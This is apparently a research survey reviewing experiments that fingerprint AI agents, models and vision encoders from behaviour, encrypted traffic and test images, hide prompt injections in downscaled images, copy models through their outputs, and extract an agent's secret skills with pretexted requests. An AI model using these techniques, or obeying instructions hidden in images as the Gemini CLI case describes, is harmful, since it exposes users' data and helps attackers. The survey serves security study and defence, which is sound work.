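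The other three systems came from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and each used its own company's model. Because the harness and the model changed together, the experiment cannot show which one made a system identifiable. The three systems' encryption handshakes and headers were so alike that the classifier never identified Gemini correctly from either, but the systems differed in how they moved the mouse and typed.

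The perfect score also comes from a small sample on a single website. Thirty runs without an error are compatible with a true error rate of up to about 10 per cent for each agent. Kang and colleagues did not test whether the classifier would recognise a later version of the same product.

Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria collected far more data for *FP-Agent*, with 1,000 sessions from each of seven browsing agents. They also asked 56 students to do the same three tasks: book a flight, shop and post on a forum. A classifier using behaviour alone told the agents apart with an F1 score of 0.999, but it had been trained on all three tasks. When they trained it on two and tested it on the third, the score fell to between 0.63 and 0.80. Adding information about the browser, such as its fonts and screen size, raised this to between 0.93 and 0.97.

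Two of the seven agents are open source, so the researchers could compare how those agents typed with their code. Skyvern's code inserts all but the last 20 characters of a long text at once, then types the rest with 10 milliseconds between keys. The website recorded this pattern, with gaps averaging 9.5 milliseconds. Browser Use fires extra events because its code clears each text field before filling it. The harness produces these patterns, so they would remain if the developer switched models.

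Some habits are harder to attribute to either the model or the harness. Claude's browser extension normally fills in a field all at once, but it switched to individual keystrokes when instructed to. No other agent switched. The harness supported both methods, but the model may have determined which one was used.

If a product always uses one known model, a site that recognises the product also knows the model. But Browser Use works with many models. Kang and colleagues ran it with GPT-5.4-mini, and Lugoloobi and colleagues ran it with six models. A site that recognises Browser Use therefore knows only the harness, and still needs a classifier trained on that harness to identify the model.

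### What encrypted traffic reveals about the model

Packet sizes are revealing because encryption hides the content of a message much better than its length. *Whisper Leak* states that, for the usual methods, size(ciphertext) = size(plaintext) + C, where C is a small constant. Many services send each token as soon as the model produces it. If every token travels in its own message, an observer can record the length of each token and the gap before the next. For example, the message for "catastrophe" is eight bytes longer than the one for "cat".

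A larger model usually needs more computation for each token, and models trained differently choose different words and formatting. Alhazbi and colleagues showed in *LLMs Have Rhythm* (2025) that the gaps between tokens form a signature of the model, which an observer can still detect after the response has crossed a network.

*A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* provides the most detailed numbers, based on 60,000 conversations recorded by sending 60 prompts to each of ten models, 100 times per prompt. The researchers computed 168 statistics from the size, direction and timing of the packets and used them to train a random forest, another method that combines many decision trees. It identified the model with 97.7 per cent accuracy, compared with 10 per cent by chance. Accuracy was 95.7 per cent in an analysis that used only one conversation for each model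 and prompt, and 92.2 per cent with 20 candidate models.

Timing alone gave 66.5 per cent. The best signal was the size and spacing of bursts (unbroken runs of packets in one direction), which alone gave 94.2 per cent. The researchers also estimated how many bits of information each signal provides. Identifying one of ten equally likely models takes log₂(10), or 3.32 bits, and the number of bytes in each burst provided an estimated 3.02 bits.

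The size of the smallest burst in a response weakens this result as evidence about the models themselves. It barely varied for any given model and took eight different values across the ten models. The researchers suggest that the serving software may add records whose length depends on the model. Repeating the model's name in every message, for example, would have this effect. The researchers therefore treat the signature as belonging to the whole deployed system. If such records are the cause, a provider could remove much of the signal by making them all the same length.

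The models were also small, with 3 to 15 billion parameters, and all ran on one server. A commercial service spreads its customers over many machines, and its speed changes with demand. The prompts were text, whereas a computer-use agent repeatedly uploads screenshots. If the agent's harness waits for each complete response before acting, the provider can send the response all at once, and the observer would then see only its total size and delay.

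The classifier's accuracy fell from 93.2 to 69.5 per cent when the researchers wrapped each prompt in extra instructions. It fell to between 75 and 89 per cent when they changed the temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are. But the classifier had learned from conversations with the original settings, and an attacker who retrained it would probably recover some of the lost accuracy, as happened with random delays on websites.

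### What the same traffic reveals about the user

The same packets can also show what the user is doing. The benchmark study kept the model fixed and tested whether the model's response alone could reveal which of six kinds of request the user had made, such as writing code or summarising a text. The response revealed the right kind 67.4 per cent of the time, compared with 16.7 per cent for guessing. In another test, teams of agents worked on ten kinds of task, all using the same small Llama model. Traffic from the whole team revealed the kind of task about 85 per cent of the time, and traffic from a single agent did so 66.5 to 78 per cent of the time, depending on how the team was organised.

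AgentPrint, a system that Zhang, Deng and colleagues described in 2025, monitors the encrypted connection between a user and an agent. It identifies the application and what the agent is doing, and it infers attributes of the user from a record of use over time. The observer does not need to know which model the agent uses.

In *Whisper Leak*, which is also about users, McDonald and Bar Or of Microsoft tested, for each of 28 hosted models, whether they could detect conversations about the legality of money laundering among 11,716 unrelated questions. They projected that if only one conversation in 10,000 were about this topic, an observer could find 5 to 20 per cent of those conversations on 17 of the models without a single false alarm.

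The sample cannot support that projection. One false alarm among 11,716 questions corresponds to 0.85 per 10,000. An observer who finds 20 per cent of the target conversations would have 0.2 correct detections for every 0.85 false alarms, and precision would fall from 100 to 19 per cent. The experiment shows that the topic affects the traffic, but it cannot show that false alarms would be rare enough for mass surveillance.

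After the researchers reported the problem, OpenAI and Microsoft began adding random text to each message to disguise its length. In a test on GPT-4o mini, this reduced the attack's score, a combined measure of precision and recall, from 97.5 to 92.9 out of 100. This padding should also obscure the burst sizes that identified the model in the benchmark, although the benchmark didn't include a test of this.

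### What an attacker gains from the name

An attacker who knows the model's name can reuse old attacks on it and develop new ones. Pasquini and colleagues describe two ways to develop new attacks. If the model is open, the attacker can download a copy, use its internal calculations to design an injection that works on it, and then send the injection to the real application. If the model is proprietary, the attacker can practise through the provider's API, where the application's owner cannot see the failed attempts or limit their number.

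Lugoloobi and colleagues point out that a website could also treat models differently. It could show a malicious instruction only to the model it targets, so that an auditor using another model would find a harmless page. It could also serve confusing pages that make an expensive model spend more tokens at the user's cost, or give false information to a competitor's agent. They did not carry out these attacks. Pasquini and colleagues demonstrated a two-stage attack that first identifies the model and then builds a prompt injection for it.

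None of these experiments identified the vision encoder, so an attacker who wants to tailor an image to it needs information beyond the agent's ordinary browsing.

### From a fixed list to the open web

In laboratory tests, the classifier chooses from a short list of models. When Lugoloobi and colleagues gave it only two options, macro-F1 was about 0.97, but with 14 in the same test it was between 0.74 and 0.78. A real site would get visits from more models, in more harnesses, and the list would keep changing. Lugoloobi and colleagues used GPT-5.4 as their OpenAI model, but by the time Kang and colleagues ran their study, also in 2026, the ChatGPT agent was using GPT-6.1 Sol. Retraining the classifier takes about three seconds, but someone first has to collect labelled sessions from each new model and harness.

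The laboratory experiments also use an equal share of traffic from each model. Suppose a classifier recognises 75 per cent of model A's sessions and wrongly assigns 2 per cent of all other sessions to A. With 14 equally common models, its precision for A (the share of sessions labelled A that really come from A) is 74 per cent. If A makes up only 1 per cent of sessions, its precision falls to 27 per cent.

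Lugoloobi and colleagues also assume that the site already knows the visitor is an agent. Sites may be able to detect this at present. The seven agents in *FP-Agent* jumped straight to whatever they clicked, while people moved the mouse across the page, and the classifier hardly ever confused the two. But the classifier had been trained on those same seven agents. In a test of the free bot controls from Cloudflare, a large web-security company, the controls fully blocked only Manus, which identifies itself, and the other six agents finished their tasks.

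How much these errors matter depends on how the site uses the guess. Blocking a model based on a 27 per cent guess would turn away many of the wrong visitors. An attacker can tolerate far more mistakes, because an injection meant for model A usually has no consequences for the attacker when it fails on model B, unless somebody notices it.

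## Experiments that identify the visual components from test images

A paying customer can choose the images an agent sees, which allows a more direct test of its vision encoder than ordinary browsing, which reveals little. Two images that look nothing alike to a person can produce nearly identical vectors in one particular encoder. If a service treats those images as alike, it probably uses that encoder.

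### The Pre-trained Encoder Inference attack

*Pre-trained Encoder Inference* (Fu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) presents an attack based on this principle, called PEI. The attacker begins with a few ordinary photographs and a list of published encoders that the service might be using. For each candidate encoder f and photograph t, the attacker starts from an image x of random noise and adjusts its pixels to minimise ‖f(x) − f(t)‖², the squared distance between the two images' vectors. The finished image doesn't resemble the photograph, but the candidate encoder represents the two almost identically. Other encoders usually don't, because they respond to different features.

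The attacker then shows both images to the service. If the service is an image classifier, the attacker checks whether both images get the same label. If it is a chatbot, the attacker can ask it to rate their similarity from 0 to 1. The candidate's score is the average over all the pairs.

The last step is to decide whether one score stands out. The attacker converts each candidate's score to a z-score by subtracting the average of all the candidates' scores and dividing by their standard deviation. Fu and colleagues name a candidate only if its z-score is above 1.7 and no other candidate's is.

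The experiments used 10 photographs and five noise images for each, or 50 noise images per candidate encoder. They assumed that the attacker can query the candidate encoders but not download them, so each adjustment to an image took 200 queries to work out. With 100 adjustments per image, that comes to a million queries per candidate, or about $100 at commercial prices. All of these queries go to the candidate encoder, so the owner of the target service sees only a few hundred strange images.

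### The test on LLaVA

Fu and colleagues tested PEI on LLaVA-1.5-13B, an open model that answers questions about images. Its encoder belongs to CLIP, a family of models that OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions. The seven candidates were the true encoder, three other CLIP encoders and three from OpenCLIP, an independent reproduction of CLIP. Fu and colleagues then removed the true encoder from the list and recalculated the z-scores.

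| Candidate | Score | z-score | z-score without the true encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14-336px (true encoder) | 0.73 | 1.88 | – |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 1.52 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-H/14 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.15 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 | 0.62 | −0.23 | 0.13 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 0.61 | −0.37 | −0.09 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-L/14 | 0.61 | −0.37 | −0.09 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 0.57 | −1.31 | −1.62 |

The attack was right both times, naming the true encoder when it was on the list and naming nothing when it wasn't, although CLIP ViT-B/32 came close to the threshold. CLIP ViT-L/14, the version of the true encoder that takes smaller images, scored no better than the OpenCLIP models. PEI can therefore tell closely related encoders apart, but it might miss an encoder that a developer has modified.

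The researchers had more data on image classifiers. They built 18, using six encoders and three sets of images. PEI identified the encoder in 16 and returned none for the other two. When the researchers removed the true encoder from the candidate list for six of these classifiers, PEI returned a wrong encoder for one, although they write that the attack never does this.

The z-score can also make weak evidence look strong. For one food classifier, only one of the true encoder's 50 noise images got the same label as its photograph, and none of the other candidates' images did. This gave the true encoder a z-score of 2.04, the highest possible with six candidates. A z-score calculated this way cannot exceed (n − 1)/√n for n candidates. With four candidates the limit is 1.5, so an attacker using the 1.7 threshold could never identify the encoder, however clear the result.

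### What an attacker gains from knowing the encoder

Once they knew LLaVA's encoder, Fu and colleagues used it to make misleading images. They made a picture of plain text containing false health information, then adjusted a second image until the encoder gave it nearly the same vector. A person sees only a harmless mosaic in the second image, but LLaVA read out the false claims. They show two examples and did not try the method with a wrong encoder, so it is unclear how much identifying the encoder helped.

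They did make that comparison for copying. They sent 50,000 images to a classifier that sorts small pictures into ten categories, and trained surrogates on the labels it returned. A surrogate built on the correct encoder agreed with the target on 93 per cent of test images. One built on a wrong encoder agreed on 69 per cent, and a small network trained from scratch agreed on 16 per cent. However, the target was only a small classifier on top of an unmodified encoder. In a multimodal agent, the encoder is a much smaller part of what the attacker would have to copy.

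Knowing the exact encoder does not guarantee control over the model's answers. In *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026) had full access to the encoders of four open models. Their slightly altered images made the models describe the original picture wrongly at least 93 per cent of the time. Making a model describe a specific different picture worked up to 47 per cent of the time on Granite-Vision, but only about 2 per cent on Phi-3.5-Vision. If other models resist as well as Phi-3.5-Vision does, PEI's test images could produce no reaction even with the correct encoder.

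### Does the attack carry over to current models?

PEI can only identify an encoder that is on the attacker's list. LLaVA was an easy target because it used a published encoder without changing it. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) compares six open models and notes that the LLaVA models use CLIP and Idefics3 uses SigLIP, while the Qwen models use encoders trained for Qwen itself. An attacker can still add Qwen's encoders to the list, because Alibaba publishes the weights, but can't add an encoder that a company trains and never releases.

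Images made to attack one encoder also affect others. *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* (2026), a study of attacks on agents with price limits, includes a small test of this that it describes as preliminary. Images made for a CLIP encoder succeeded 82 per cent of the time on that encoder, 52 per cent on EVA-CLIP, 45 per cent on SigLIP and 39 per cent on InternViT. A single success would therefore favour CLIP over EVA-CLIP by only about 1.6 to 1. With 20 images, the attacker could expect about 16 successes on CLIP and 10 on EVA-CLIP, making the two easier to tell apart. This works only if the attacker has measured how each candidate responds, and a secret encoder could have any success rate.

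The language model adds more uncertainty, because it doesn't use everything that the encoder passes to it. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding-Driven Attack*, compared the image regions that mattered most to LLaVA with those that mattered most to a CLIP encoder of the type it uses. For the top fifth of each, the shared area divided by the total area covered was 0.11, which is what two random selections of that size would give. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* examined 83 images chosen because Qwen3-VL had barely reacted to changes in them. A simple classifier could usually detect the change from the encoder's output, but the models' answers rarely changed.

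Attackers who only want to mislead a model may not need to identify its encoder. In *One Attack to Fool Them All*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) altered images using three open CLIP encoders and sent them to ten commercial models. On average, the models described the attacker's chosen scene instead of the real one 77 per cent of the time, with rates of 77 per cent for GPT-5.4 and 82 per cent for Claude 4.6. Earlier methods using the same encoders reached 36 and 44 per cent. Nie and colleagues improved on them by matching several of the encoders' later layers instead of only the last, and by favouring changes that worked on all three.

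These results don't show that GPT-5.4 or Claude uses CLIP, because Nie and colleagues designed their images to work on as many encoders as possible, while PEI needs images that work on only one. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) offers a slightly more specific clue. Its attacks transferred worst between encoders that cut images into patches of different sizes, and attacks built with CLIP encoders that use 32-pixel patches worked well against Claude 3.7. But an encoder's training also affects how well attacks transfer, so this is weak evidence about Claude's patch size.

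Some models have no separate encoder to find. Fuyu, for example, uses a single linear step to convert patches of pixels into vectors for the language model. *The Vision Encoder as a Privacy Boundary* (Zhou, Wu et al., 2026) found that these vectors keep enough detail to rebuild readable text from the image. PEI would probably work poorly on such models, because it relies on very different images having nearly the same vectors. An attacker could still test for a known model of this kind, but that would identify the whole model rather than a reusable part.

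None of these studies from 2025 and 2026 identifies the encoder of a commercial model. When the true encoder is secret, a clear PEI match suggests that the service uses the candidate encoder or a very similar one. If no candidate stands out, the encoder may be missing from the list, the developer may have retrained it, or the language model may obscure its effect. Even a correct match may not identify the whole model, because developers often reuse the same components, as Huang, Tong and Chen (2026) point out in *Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models*.

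### Six services that return images

Services that return a picture give an observer more to compare. In *Vision-Encoder Behavioral Fingerprints of Image-to-Image Generative Models*, Hill (2026) asked six commercial services to reproduce 200 images exactly, three times each. The services were gpt-image-1, Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, Flux Kontext, Qwen Image Edit and two versions of Stable Diffusion (SDXL and SD3). The images were photographs, portraits and AI-generated pictures, all slightly altered beforehand.

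Hill measured how much each result's content had changed from the clean original, using the open encoder DINOv2, and how well the two images' brightness patterns matched. Hill then assigned each result to the service whose average measurements were closest. These assignments were correct 51.4 per cent of the time, compared with 16.7 per cent for guessing. The rate varied from 26 per cent for Gemini to 70 per cent for gpt-image-1.

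Flux, Qwen and Gemini stayed close to the original image, while gpt-image-1 and the two Stable Diffusion models changed it more. Hill attributes the difference to training, because the first three learned from examples of edited images and the others started as text-to-image models. Six services are too few to confirm that explanation. Hill also chose how strongly the two Stable Diffusion models could change an image, and a different setting might have kept them closer to the original.

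The method needs the clean original image. Two other methods that used only the output reached 37 and 22 per cent. They did worst on the services that copy most faithfully, since a nearly perfect copy contains little besides the original picture. Despite the paper's title, the method does not identify the encoders inside the services, and Hill used DINOv2 as a measuring tool. The method can't be applied to an agent that returns only text and clicks, because there is no output picture to measure.

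Hill also tried to identify encoders directly, in a separate test of five open ones, but failed. Hill hypothesised that altering an image might shift an encoder's patch vectors in a characteristic spatial pattern, mapped these shifts for 15 images, and tried to match each map to the right encoder. The accuracy was zero because the maps depended far more on the picture than on the encoder. This may also explain why the accuracy was below the 20 per cent expected from guessing, since each map was compared with averages that included the same picture as seen by the other four encoders but not by the correct one.

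Hill then grouped the shifts by type of alteration instead of by position. This raised accuracy to 27 per cent overall and 60 per cent for DINOv2, but the CLIP encoders remained almost indistinguishable. With only 15 images, the result is at most a hint that very different encoders leave different traces.

### How a system shrinks its images

Many systems shrink a large image before the encoder receives it. In 2025 the security company Trail of Bits showed in *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* that outsiders can work out how a product does this. The finding concerns the software around the model, and products with different models can use the same shrinking method.

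The three main methods for resizing images are nearest-neighbour, bilinear and bicubic. Nearest-neighbour copies single pixels, while the other two blend neighbouring pixels with different weights. Software libraries also implement each method slightly differently. Trail of Bits sent images of checkerboards, concentric circles, stripes and slanted edges, and looked for blurring, false patterns, odd colours and halos around edges. These flaws were usually enough to identify both the method and the library's implementation of it.

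Suppose a system uses nearest-neighbour scaling to shrink an image from 1,024 by 1,024 pixels to 256 by 256. It keeps one pixel from each 4 by 4 block and discards the other 15. If the kept pixel is black (0) and the rest are white (255), the block's average brightness is 255 × 15 ÷ 16, or about 239. A person looking at the original block sees a very pale grey, but the shrunken pixel is black. Averaging the block would produce a pixel of about 239, so the output shows which of the two methods the system used.

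Libraries can also differ in which of the 16 pixels they keep. A tester could send 16 versions of the image, each with a different position blackened, and see which one turns black. The tester can then control everything the model sees by changing only 65,536 of the original 1,048,576 pixels, about 6 per cent. Bicubic shrinking takes more calculation because it blends 16 pixels with unequal weights, but an attacker can concentrate the changes on the pixels with the largest weights.

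An attacker can hide instructions in an image that become readable only after the system shrinks it. Trail of Bits demonstrated this on Google's Gemini CLI (a command-line assistant), Vertex AI Studio, Gemini's website and API, Google Assistant on an Android phone, and Genspark, an AI agent product. In the Gemini CLI demonstration, an uploaded picture caused the assistant to email the user's calendar data to the attacker. This depended on a default setting for Zapier, a service that connects apps, that let the assistant use Zapier's tools without the user's approval. The attack exposed the user's data but nothing about the model's weights.

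Trail of Bits recommends limiting the size of uploads instead of shrinking images. If a product has to shrink them, the company recommends showing users the version that the model receives. Vertex AI Studio showed the full-size image, so users could not see the hidden text. Trail of Bits considers general protection against prompt injection more important than either measure, and says that text in an image should never trigger a sensitive action without the user's explicit approval.

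Trail of Bits did not publish success rates, but later studies did. *Chameleon* (2025) reports that attacks succeeded 84.5 per cent of the time when they adjusted their images in response to the model's answers, compared with 32.1 per cent for fixed images. In *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*, Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026) instead blended text into textures such as leaves and woven cloth, so that it became readable only when the image was very small.

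The researchers' images worked 59 per cent of the time on four commercial models when shrunk from 512 pixels across to 64, but only 18 per cent of the time at 128 pixels and less than 6 per cent at 336. An agent that shrinks its screenshots only slightly is therefore fairly safe from this version of the attack. Two web agents rarely acted on the hidden text even when they noticed it. They took a suspicious action in about 4 per cent of cases, compared with about 2 per cent for images made with a simpler method.

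Blurring, compressing or masking the images made almost no difference. A check that compared the text readable at full size with the text readable in nine smaller versions reduced successful attacks from 61 to 24 per cent. After the researchers adapted their images to the check, it still reduced success from 42.5 to 15 per cent. It raised no false alarms on 70 harmless images, but with a sample of that size the true rate could be as high as about 4 per cent. The check has to read each image ten times, and the researchers did not measure the delay.

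### What visual processing leaks about the picture

A side channel is information that leaks from how a computer does its work, such as how long it takes. In visual processing, side channels mostly reveal the contents of the images a model processes. *Shape and Substance* (Hadad and Guri, 2026) studied models that run on the user's own computer, where another program without administrator rights is used to gather information about the images.

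The leak comes from how newer models split large images into tiles. LLaVA-NeXT cuts an image into a grid and adds a small view of the whole. A square image becomes a 2 by 2 grid, so the model processes five pieces, while a tall image becomes a 1 by 2 grid, for three pieces. On an Intel computer, square images took about 110 seconds and tall ones about 48, so the time alone revealed the shape. A browser agent whose screenshots are always the same size would not leak anything this way.

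Hadad and Guri also counted cache misses, which occur when the processor has to fetch data from slower memory. Dense images such as X-rays caused slightly more of them than sparse documts did. Using time and cache misses together, they identified which of four kinds of image the model was processing in 84 per cent of cases. But shape alone would have given 50 per cent, because two kinds were always tall and two were always square. The images were also synthetic, and the difference in cache misses disappeared on an AMD computer with a larger cache.

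Timing reveals some of a model's design. The older LLaVA-1.5 resizes every image to the same square, so its processing time hardly changes with the image's shape. But timing is a poor way to tell the newer models apart, because square images took about 1.6 times as long as tall ones both for Qwen2-VL and in the LLaVA-NeXT test on the AMD computer.

Making every image take as long to process as a square one would hide the images' shapes, but tall images would take 126 per cent longer. Using a fixed low resolution would be faster but would lose detail. Neither would hide the cache misses. To hide those, Hadad and Guri recommend blocking ordinary programs from reading the processor's performance counters.

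The vectors inside the model can leak much more, but only to someone who can read them on the machine or in stored data. Zhou and colleagues assumed that an attacker had obtained these vectors from a log, a plug-in or a connection between two computers that share the work. They trained a decoder to reconstruct images from the vectors and tested it on pages with five-character access codes. It recovered 21 of 24 codes from Gemma4 and 22 of 24 from Fuyu, the two models they classify as encoder-free. It recovered none from Qwen3-VL or InternVL, which have encoders. A larger test gave similar results.

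The researchers conclude that an encoder protects the user's privacy by discarding fine detail. The evidence for this looks stronger in the numbers than it is, because the experiment shows only that this method of rebuilding the image failed. Qwen3-VL can read text in images, so its vectors must carry the characters in some form, and a different decoder might be able to extract them.

Zhou and colleagues also rebuilt recognisable image structure from Gemma4's key-value cache, where the model stores intermediate results to avoid recomputing them, but they did not report recovering access codes from it. In tests on the vectors themselves, adding noise still left 18 of 24 codes readable, and storing the numbers less precisely left 19. Merging neighbouring vectors left none readable, because each merged vector covered too much of the page to separate the letters. These attacks don't help identify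 an unknown model, since the attacker must know which model produced the vectors to train a decoder for them.

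## Experiments that copy a model or an agent from its work

An attacker may be able to build a working copy of an agent, called a surrogate, from a record of its inputs and outputs, without knowing which model or vision encoder it uses. Researchers have tested this since 2016, first on simple classifiers, then on language models, and recently on models that read images and agents that use tools.

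In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016), Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues copied models on the services of Amazon and BigML, where customers uploaded data and got back a model they could query over the internet. The simplest target was a logistic regression, which reports a confidence of p = 1/(1 + e^−(w·x + β)) for an input x of d numbers. The attacker wants the d + 1 unknown numbers in w and β. Since ln(p/(1 − p)) = w·x + β, each query gives one linear equation in these unknowns, and d + 1 queries are usually enough to solve for them. With two inputs, for example, the query (0, 0) gives β, and (1, 0) and (0, 1) then give the two weights.

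Copying a digit-recognition model on Amazon took 650 queries and 70 seconds. Copying decision trees on BigML took up to 4,013 queries and 35 minutes, because the attacker had to find each branch by changing the inputs and watching for a new confidence value. All the copies matched their targets on every input tested. When a service returned only the predicted label, other attacks still produced copies that matched their targets on more than 99 per cent of inputs, but some needed up to 100 times as many queries. The researchers had trained the target models in their own accounts, so they did not take anyone's private model.

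Language models have far too many parameters for this approach, so later attackers trained surrogates on the target's answers. Krishna, Tomar and colleagues copied four models this way in *Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs* (2019). All four were built on BERT, a language model that Google had published. The researchers queried the models with text from Wikipedia, adding a garbled question when the task needed one, and trained a fresh copy of BERT on the replies.

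| Task | Query cost | Target's accuracy (%) | Surrogate's accuracy (%) | Agreement with target (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge whether a sentence is positive | $62 | 93.1 | 91.4 | 94.9 |
| Judge whether one sentence follows from another | $388 | 85.8 | 77.8 | 82.2 |
| Find an answer in a passage (F1) | $115 | 90.6 | 86.1 | 86.6 |
| Answer yes-or-no questions | $5 | 76.1 | 66.8 | 72.5 |

Even random strings of words worked for some tasks, producing a surrogate with 90.1 per cent accuracy on the first task. The yes-or-no result is weaker than it looks, because always giving the more common answer would score 62.1 per cent. The surrogate gained only about a third of the target's advantage over that score. With 50 times as many queries, its accuracy rose to 72.7 per cent.

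The passage-reading surrogate picked up some of its target's quirks. It agreed with the target on 59.2 per cent of new garbled questions, whereas five versions of the target trained on the same real data agreed with each other on only 53.0 per cent. Krishna and colleagues, who ran both tests, took the surrogate's score as a sign of poor fidelity. The surrogate had a large head start because both models began as BERT.

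### Ability or style

By 2023 developers were training open models on ChatGPT's answers, and some reported nearly matching it. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues trained imitations with up to 13 billion parameters on as many as 150 million tokens of conversation. Crowd workers rated about 70 per cent of the imitations' answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. But on standard tests of knowledge and coding, the imitations did no better than the models they had started from.

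The imitations had learned to copy ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the imitation also used one 81 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent for the original open model and 83 per cent for a second answer from ChatGPT. Raters without expert knowledge could easily miss the errors in such fluent answers.

The same paper has evidence that imitation can transfer ability. The researchers trained other surrogates on 6,000 short factual questions and answers that ChatGPT wrote, then tested them on similar questions.

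| Training data | 7-billion model (%) | 13-billion model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No imitation data | 17 | 20 |
| Broad conversations | 10 | 15 |
| Short factual questions | 22 | 27 |

ChatGPT scored 31 per cent, so the narrow training closed about 64 per cent of the gap for the larger model and 36 per cent for the smaller one. Gudibande and colleagues argue that a model learns most of what it knows in its original training, and that a little imitation mainly teaches it how to use that knowledge. If so, imitation is more useful when the attacker's starting model is closer to the target's level.

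Later results with narrow tasks fit this account. Allouah and colleagues' small student model gained most of its skill at school mathematics from about 5,200 written solutions. *JudgeStealer* describes surrogates that learned to grade answers as GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and other models do. They picked the better of two answers with up to 87.0 per cent accuracy. The attack saves queries by asking the target only for scores. Scoring ten answers to the same question takes ten queries and yields 45 pairwise comparisons, which on average matched the target's direct comparisons 88.7 per cent of the time.

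### Copying a radiology model with ordinary photographs

An attacker trying to copy a model that reads images may lack suitable images to send it. Hospitals, for instance, keep most X-rays private. Shen, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Multimodal Model Stealing Attacks via Adversarial Domain Alignment*, showed that photographs of everyday things can partly replace X-rays. They targeted CheXagent, an open model with about 8 billion parameters that writes reports on chest X-rays, and treated it as a hosted service that returns only text.

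CheXagent will write a radiology report even for a photograph of a mushroom. An older method, Knockoff, trains the surrogate on such reports, but they are repetitive and rarely mention disease. Shen and colleagues' method, ADA-STEAL, tries to get more varied reports.

The attacker first sends the target 500 photographs from CIFAR-100, a public image collection, and trains a surrogate model on the reports it returns. Zephyr-7B, an open text-only language model, then writes new descriptions of mostly abnormal chest X-rays. For each photograph, the attacker calculates which pixel changes would make the surrogate more likely to produce one of these descriptions. Because the surrogate behaves a little like the target, the same changes often affect the target too. The attacker sends the altered photographs to the target, adds the new reports to the training data, and repeats the cycle. Three rounds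 used 1,500 queries. Zephyr's descriptions only guide the alterations, and the surrogate trains on the target's reports. When given the altered mushroom picture, CheXagent reported an enlarged heart and low lung volumes.

The paper computes the noise with a standard formula, δ = ε · sign(∇L), where L is the surrogate's error in predicting the desired description and ε is the size of the change to each pixel. It then adds δ to the photograph, which would increase the error. Attacks that aim for a particular text normally subtract δ, so the plus sign is probably a mistake.

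Shen and colleagues tested the surrogates on real X-rays, 3,858 from the MIMIC-CXR collection and 590 from IU X-Ray. CheXagent had trained on other images from MIMIC-CXR. The table gives two of their measures, which both compare a report with a radiologist's. ROUGE-L measures shared wording, and RadGraph whether the reports contain the same clinical findings.

| Model | MIMIC-CXR, ROUGE-L | MIMIC-CXR, RadGraph | IU X-Ray, ROUGE-L | IU X-Ray, RadGraph |
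|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXagent (target) | 26.5 | 20.7 | 32.2 | 26.1 |
| IDEFICS before the attack | 14.6 | 0.7 | 14.1 | 0.3 |
| IDEFICS with Knockoff | 20.2 | 12.5 | 22.9 | 14.0 |
| IDEFICS with ADA-STEAL | 23.2 | 15.6 | 29.8 | 19.4 |
| Modified CheXagent before the attack | 10.5 | 0.6 | 6.6 | 0.5 |
| Modified CheXagent with Knockoff | 23.2 | 16.3 | 26.1 | 22.0 |
| Modified CheXagent with ADA-STEAL | 24.7 | 18.7 | 26.6 | 25.8 |

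IDEFICS, a general model with 9 billion parameters, reached about three quarters of the target's RadGraph score on both collections. The modified CheXagent reached 90 and 99 per cent, but it was the target's own model with an ordinary language model in place of the medically trained one. An attacker who knows nothing about the target could not start from that model, so the IDEFICS results better indicate what such an attacker could achieve.

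Most of the improvement came from unaltered photographs. Using only these, Knockoff raised IDEFICS's RadGraph score on MIMIC-CXR from 0.7 to 12.5, and ADA-STEAL added another 3.1 points. Some of the gain may come from learning the usual form of a report, since many chest X-rays are normal and radiologists describe them in similar words. The comparison lacks a control that gives every patient the same normal report, which would show how much standard phrases alone raise the score.

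All these scores measure capability, and a surrogate could write good reports without resembling CheXagent. In a further test with a weaker target, Med-Flamingo, the surrogate scored 17.2 on ROUGE-L and the target scored 12.8. The surrogate, IDEFICS, had scored 14.6 before the attack, so it already outscored Med-Flamingo before copying anything from it.

The results depended heavily on the starting images. With less noise than in the main test, IDEFICS got a RadGraph score of 14.1 on MIMIC-CXR from photographs, 7.9 from real X-rays, and zero from pure random noise. The X-rays probably scored lower than the photographs because the added noise spoiled them. An attacker who had real X-rays could send them unaltered, so this result doesn't mean that photographs are better.

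Shen and colleagues did not test any defences. Most defences add noise to the probabilities a model returns, so they cannot protect a service that returns only text. Changing the text itself could mislead a doctor. The target model also always gave the same report for the same image, whereas many commercial models vary their answers.

### Extracting an agent's skills

An agent's performance also depends on its skills, the packaged instructions and scripts in its harness. A law firm or security company may sell access to an agent but keep its skills secret.

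The simplest way to copy an agent's skills is to ask the agent for them. In *Black-Box Skill Stealing Attack from Proprietary LLM Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote 120 requests, some plain and others with a pretext such as research or role-play, and sent them to a coding agent running five models. Plain requests obtained the exact text of the skill's main file 48 per cent of the time, counting the best of three tries. If the tries were independent and equally likely to succeed, each would succeed about 20 per cent of the time.

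The target was a popular public skill, and the agent had no special instructions to protect it, so the test shows how readily agents repeat their skills by default. The exact-match score understates how much leaked. OpenAI's Codex agent scored zero, largely because of text-encoding errors, but many of its replies contained nearly the whole file.

Wang and colleagues tried three defences. A language model that screened incoming requests blocked all 120 attacks and let through 120 harmless requests, but the attacks all came from one generator. Instructions in the skill telling the agent not to reveal it stopped exact copying, but many replies still revealed the skill's meaning. A filter on the agent's replies also removed every exact copy, but partial leaks remained. An attacker can also keep trying. If a defence let through one attack in 100, 300 independent attempts would have a 95 per cent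 chance of at least one success.

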